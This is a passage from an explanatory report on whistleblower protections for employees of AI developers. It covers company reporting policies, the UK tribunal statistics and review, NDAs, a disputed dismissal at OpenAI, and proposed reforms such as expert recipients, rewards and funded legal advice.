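OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all promise not to retaliate against people who report. xAI says more vaguely that its staff have whistleblower protections.

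None of the five appears to offer the independent recipient the signatories wanted. If the London researcher reports the skipped test, people whose pay depends on the company will decide whether skipping it mattered. None appears to accept the fourth request either. Former employees also get less attention than current staff, although they may know just as much.

Publishing a policy in full lets outsiders check such things. In 2025 the campaign post *Call on AI companies* complained that OpenAI was the only major developer to have done so. AIWI, which organised the campaign, also wants companies to publish how many reports they receive, what they do about them and how many people complain of retaliation. The EU's code of practice gives some support to the demand that companies publish their policies. It describes telling workers about the whistleblowing policy every year, and making it easy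 to find, as signs of a healthy risk culture.

Publishing figures on internal reports is harder than publishing a reporting policy. At a company with 200 staff, listing "one report about biological testing" could identify the person who made it. A low number of reports could also mean that staff don't trust the channel. An anonymous survey asking whether staff know about the channel and would use it might be more informative.

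### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey that included 16 questions about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Overall |
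|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | F |

The governance grade is more relevant because three of its four indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the policy is public, how good it is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is the company's structure and legal mission. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, so Anthropic's B might reflect its unusual corporate structure as much as its reporting channel. xAI didn't answer the survey, so the experts had less evidence about it than about the other four companies.

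The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its criteria reflect that. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. This indicator affects the overall grade but not the governance grade. Russell, who endorsed the "right to warn" letter, is one of the seven experts.

Meta's written policy scored reasonably well, but the institute thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute's comments on Meta are more useful than the grade because a company can promise protection in its policy and still try to silence critics.

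A case at Alibaba, which also develops AI models, shows how badly an internal channel can fail. According to the Future of Life Institute, an employee said in August 2021 that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, and went public after the company ignored her internal complaints. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but in November it also dismissed the employee for "spreading false information". It dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case as well. Its chief executive had called the incident shameful and promised zero tolerance of harassment. Staff considering using the same company's channel for a safety concern will presumably remember the case, even though it had nothing to do with AI safety.

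### What the UK review found

The British government commissioned the accountancy firm Grant Thornton to write *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain*. The firm's researchers carried out 35 interviews in late 2023: 14 with whistleblowers, eight with employers' representatives and 13 with officials from prescribed persons. They also held six focus groups, reviewed 67 publications and analysed tribunal statistics. They tried using an AI model to extract information from tribunal judgments, but it made too many errors for the results to be usable.

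The researchers didn't reach an overall verdict on the system. They warned that their evidence leans towards bad experiences, because a worker whose manager quietly fixes a problem rarely comes to anyone's attention. Fourteen whistleblowers are also far too few to show how often employers retaliate, though the interviews are better evidence of how things go wrong.

Most of the whistleblowers said their employer had victimised them. Most also hadn't known their legal rights when they made their report, and a worker can lose protection by choosing the wrong words or recipient. One of the publications reviewed found that fewer than half of workers knew whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy.

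Some participants pointed out that no British prescribed person specifically covers technology. Public administration, health and finance accounted for 96% of the qualifying reports that prescribed persons recorded, although the researchers found errors in those figures. Regulators therefore have much more experience with reports from those sectors than with reports from technology workers.

An official from one prescribed person said that the regulator sometimes asks an organisation for assurances about a reported problem, and the organisation then works out who reported it. Some regulators go to considerable lengths to hide that a whistleblower exists, so it makes sense for the London researcher to ask how a regulator handles this before giving any details.

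Several sources in the review made the more basic criticism that a tribunal decides how the employer treated the worker, but nothing in the process makes the employer fix the original problem. The researcher could win a large award while engineers carried on using the untested model. One whistleblower called reporting an "all or nothing gamble", and some who had won their cases still thought they had ended up worse off.

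### How often do whistleblowers win?

Lawyers and campaigners often say that only 3% of whistleblowing claims succeed. The figure is real, but England (2023), a barrister, explains in *'Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing'* why it misleads. It comes from official statistics for 2020–21, when workers brought 1,961 whistleblowing claims. The full breakdown was:

| Outcome | Share of claims |
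|---|---|
| Settled through Acas | 33% |
| Withdrawn, including after a private settlement | 28% |
| Dismissed after the worker withdrew | 11% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Struck out by the tribunal | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Won by default | 1% |
| Other | 4% |

Only 13% of claims reached a decision at a full hearing, and workers won about a quarter of those. England estimates that roughly two-thirds of all claims ended in a settlement. That may be too high, since it assumes that most people who withdrew had settled, and some will have withdrawn because they ran out of money or energy.

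Grant Thornton counted differently and found that 38% of whistleblowing claims closed between 2014 and 2021 ended in the employee's favour, close to the 42% for all types of claim. It probably counted Acas settlements as favourable, because wins and Acas settlements together come to 37% in the table above.

Whistleblowers do much worse at trial. Across all types of claim in 2020–21, workers won 8% of claims at a hearing and lost 5%, so they won about 60% of the cases that judges decided. One explanation is that employers settle the strong whistleblowing cases to avoid publicity, which leaves weaker ones for trial. Another is that the legal tests are hard to meet. The statistics can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't show how much anyone received in a settlement.

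More recent figures look worse. Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* reports that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded in the second quarter of 2025–26. Empowering People Group's *Whistleblowing tribunal claims are rising* specifies that none succeeded "at a full hearing". Many cases may have settled. Even so, a 3% success rate would have produced about 15 wins, so either claims have become weaker or tribunals recorded outcomes differently.

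Matt Wishart, a lawyer at Halborns who defends employers, thinks many whistleblowing claims are ordinary grievances that workers have relabelled. Workers have had good reason to do this because whistleblowing claims are exempt from the two-year service requirement for ordinary unfair dismissal. When that requirement is cut in January, the number of relabelled claims may fall.

### Why have claims risen so fast?

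Whistleblowing claims rose from 2,928 to 6,842 in one year, according to statistics published in June 2026 and reported in *Employment tribunal claims* by Ollivent (2026) of the law firm Linklaters. In November, experts still disagreed about why. *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports* (Hodge, 2026) lists three possible explanations: workers trust the system more, companies are behaving worse, or AI tools have made it quicker to complain.

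The second explanation can't account for much of the increase. Claims for unfair dismissal and disability discrimination also roughly doubled, and employers' conduct is unlikely to have worsened that much in all these areas within 12 months.

Part of the increase may not be real. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) explains that the breakdown by type of claim covers only cases on a newer computer system. If tribunals moved more of their work onto that system, every category would appear to grow. The same publication reports that total claims by individual workers rose 28% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. The periods don't match exactly, but a doubling in almost every category is hard to reconcile with that figure.

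Applications for interim relief, which can keep a dismissed whistleblower on full pay, used to number about 20 a year. Ollivent cites June 2026 guidance in which the tribunals' presidents say that most tribunals now receive about 20 a month, and attribute the rise partly to AI tools. This hurts an AI researcher with a strong case, because judges have to find it among many weak ones.

American figures also show many settlements and few rulings. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 US laws, recorded 891 good outcomes for workers in the 2023 financial year. All but 23 were settlements. In those 23 cases, OSHA found reasonable cause to believe that the employer had retaliated.

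### Do unenforceable secrecy terms still silence people?

The US Government Accountability Office's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (March 2026) reported that non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) probably deter people from speaking out. It draws on interviews with four federal agencies and with specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most of the specialists thought that broad or unclear NDAs deter people, and two said that the cost of asking a lawyer what an NDA means does too.

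This is the opinion of people who see many cases, but GAO didn't measure how many reports NDAs prevent. Publications in the UK review make a similar claim about Britain, where workers without legal training may not know about section 43J.

*Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr, examines employer reviews on the website Glassdoor. After California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws against NDAs that hide unlawful conduct at work, workers in those states wrote more negative reviews and became less likely to conceal details about themselves in industries where NDAs are common.

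The study shows that changing the law on NDAs can change what people say in public. It is less clear how well this applies to AI, because the laws mainly concerned issues like harassment and discrimination, and posting an anonymous review is much less risky than telling a regulator about a confidential safety test.

Research on non-compete clauses helps explain why a void term still deters people. A 2020 study by Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara used a survey of about 11,500 American workers. Those with non-competes were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states where courts don't enforce the clauses. Many said the clause was an important reason for turning down a job, and people who expected a lawsuit were more likely to cite it.

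Prescott and Starr later told some workers whether their non-competes were enforceable. This changed their beliefs, but some still said an unenforceable clause would affect their decision about a new job. If NDAs work the same way, an email telling staff that they may always contact a regulator will help, but it won't fully undo the effect of a contract that appears to forbid it.

### A disputed dismissal at OpenAI

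In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president who led its product policy team. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the following month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. She had told colleagues she feared it would harm some users. She also thought the company's measures against child exploitation material weren't good enough, and that OpenAI couldn't reliably keep teenagers away from adult content.

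OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The order of events proves little, because someone who objects to a product can also mistreat a colleague. Showing that the allegation was false wouldn't be enough either, because a company can honestly believe a mistaken complaint and dismiss the person for the supposed misconduct rather than the objection. But a company that wants to remove a critic has a strong reason to look for such a complaint.

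The most useful evidence would be internal:

- When did the colleague complain, and did managers already know about the objections?
- Who decided on the dismissal, and what had that person said about the critic?
- Did the company investigate properly and hear both sides?
- What happened to other executives who faced similar allegations?
- Did other people who opposed the product keep their jobs?

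The company holds nearly all the evidence. In Britain, an employee dismissed after objecting to adult mode would also need to have reported facts, such as "our filter missed 30 of 100 test images", and not just said that it was a bad idea. A recent recruit might also have to prove the reason for the dismissal.

The EU's rule on the burden of proof would help the Dublin colleague a great deal, because the company would have to justify the dismissal. But an employee who expects to be disciplined could make a report first to strengthen their position. An employer with good records of the misconduct should still win.

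### Do whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud?

Campaigners and politicians often say that whistleblowers uncover about 40% of fraud. The figure comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body that surveys its members about cases they have investigated. In its 2018 report, 40% of 2,690 cases were first detected through a tip, and in its 2024 report, 43% of 1,921 cases were.

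Not all the tips in the 2024 report came from whistleblowers. Employees provided 52% of them, and most of the rest came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 22% of the cases, plus an unknown share of those exposed by anonymous tips.

The cases also involve people who cheated their own employer, for example by stealing stock or submitting false invoices. Companies usually welcome reports of that kind, but they are likely to react differently to an employee who reveals that the company itself misled the public about a safety test. Because the survey covers only discovered fraud, it can't show what share of all fraud is discovered.

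*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, is closer to the situation of an AI employee. They examined 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had brought 17% of them to light. Neither figure measures how often insiders reveal dangerous AI systems, and nobody seems to have comparable data on that.

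### Banning the clause itself

A contract term can frighten people even if it is void, so the best reform is probably to stop companies from writing such terms. The SEC already punishes companies for them under Rule 21F-17. According to GAO, it brought a record 11 cases in the 2024 financial year. OSHA will not approve a settlement of a retaliation complaint if its terms restrict future reports to the government. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority makes the firms it regulates state in settlement agreements that workers can still make protected disclosures. The government could impose the same duty on AI developers, who would only need to add a paragraph to their agreements.

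A ban on all NDAs in settlements, one of the suggestions Grant Thornton collected, would go much further, but some whistleblowers want secrecy too. One interviewee settled because tribunal judgments are searchable online and they didn't want future employers to find the case. Companies would also pay less to settle if they couldn't buy any confidentiality. A better rule would ban terms that restrict reports of wrongdoing and let employees decide whether to keep their own names private.

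### Protecting equity

The best evidence that departing employees' equity needs protection comes from OpenAI's exit agreements, which most of those who left apparently signed. One company's documents can't show how common the problem is. But the same reasoning applies to any private developer that controls who can sell shares, and a legal claim that takes years is a poor substitute for being able to sell in the next tender offer.

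A law could forbid companies from cancelling people's vested equity or excluding them from share sales because they criticised the company or made a protected report. Companies would still need some remedy against a person who steals model weights. They could sue that person for damages and ask a court to freeze the shares, but they could no longer decide the matter themselves.

Unvested equity is a harder case because it is mostly payment for future work. Letting everyone who resigns in protest keep it would be expensive and would reward some people for leaving just before they would have been dismissed. It makes more sense to compensate people for unvested equity only when they prove retaliation.

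### Naming an expert recipient

An official body with technical staff to receive reports would help the London researcher more than a new right to sue, because it could investigate the skipped test while that still mattered. The UK's AI Security Institute is the obvious candidate, but it relies partly on developers' cooperation to test their models before release and might hesitate to upset them. Some whistleblowers and lawyers in the UK review complained that regulators in other industries had grown too close to the companies they oversee. A separate unit for reports within the institute, with the power to demand documents, would reduce that risk.

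The number of reports would be another problem. GAO notes that the SEC and the US tax authority receive many submissions that don't qualify for an award, and that handling them can delay the good ones. An AI body open to everyone would probably receive many reports from people whose only concern was a strange conversation with a chatbot. It could accept reports only from people who work with a developer, as the EU's AI Office does.

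### Paying rewards

Financial rewards seem to encourage whistleblowing. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the alleged frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can receive a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The SEC has paid whistleblowers about $2.2 billion so far and the US tax authority has paid $1.4 billion, according to the law firm Outten & Golden (2026).

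Whistleblower rewards would do less for AI safety, since the money usually comes from a penalty and many dangerous acts carry none. Even where there is a penalty, it may be too small. The maximum for breaking a safety framework under California's SB 53 is $1 million. If the state paid whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty, as the SEC does, they would get at most $300,000, which is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. Rewards can also tempt people to wait while the wrongdoing, and therefore the penalty, gets bigger. If a model is dangerous, the harm from that delay could far outweigh the money.

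### Helping people before they report

Advice is the cheapest of these remedies and may prevent the most mistakes. Most of the whistleblowers in the UK review learned about their rights too late to use them well. In an hour, a lawyer could have told them which facts to include in their first email, whom to send it to and which deadlines applied. Grant Thornton also lists suggestions for mental health support, and for legal advice and some financial security during a claim.

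A small compulsory levy on the largest developers, spent by an independent body, seems the fairest way to fund legal help for employees who speak out. Employees would struggle to trust a fund that companies control, and a charity can help only a limited number of people. The levy would also pay for some bad cases, but a good adviser stops many of those early.

Employees of AI companies often need technical as well as legal advice. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously and without sharing confidential information. The London researcher could ask whether developers normally test a model for biological risks before their own engineers use it, and whether a test by a government laboratory would be an adequate substitute. If the expert said it would, then before accusing anyone of skipping the test, the researcher could ask a manager whether a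 government laboratory had done one.
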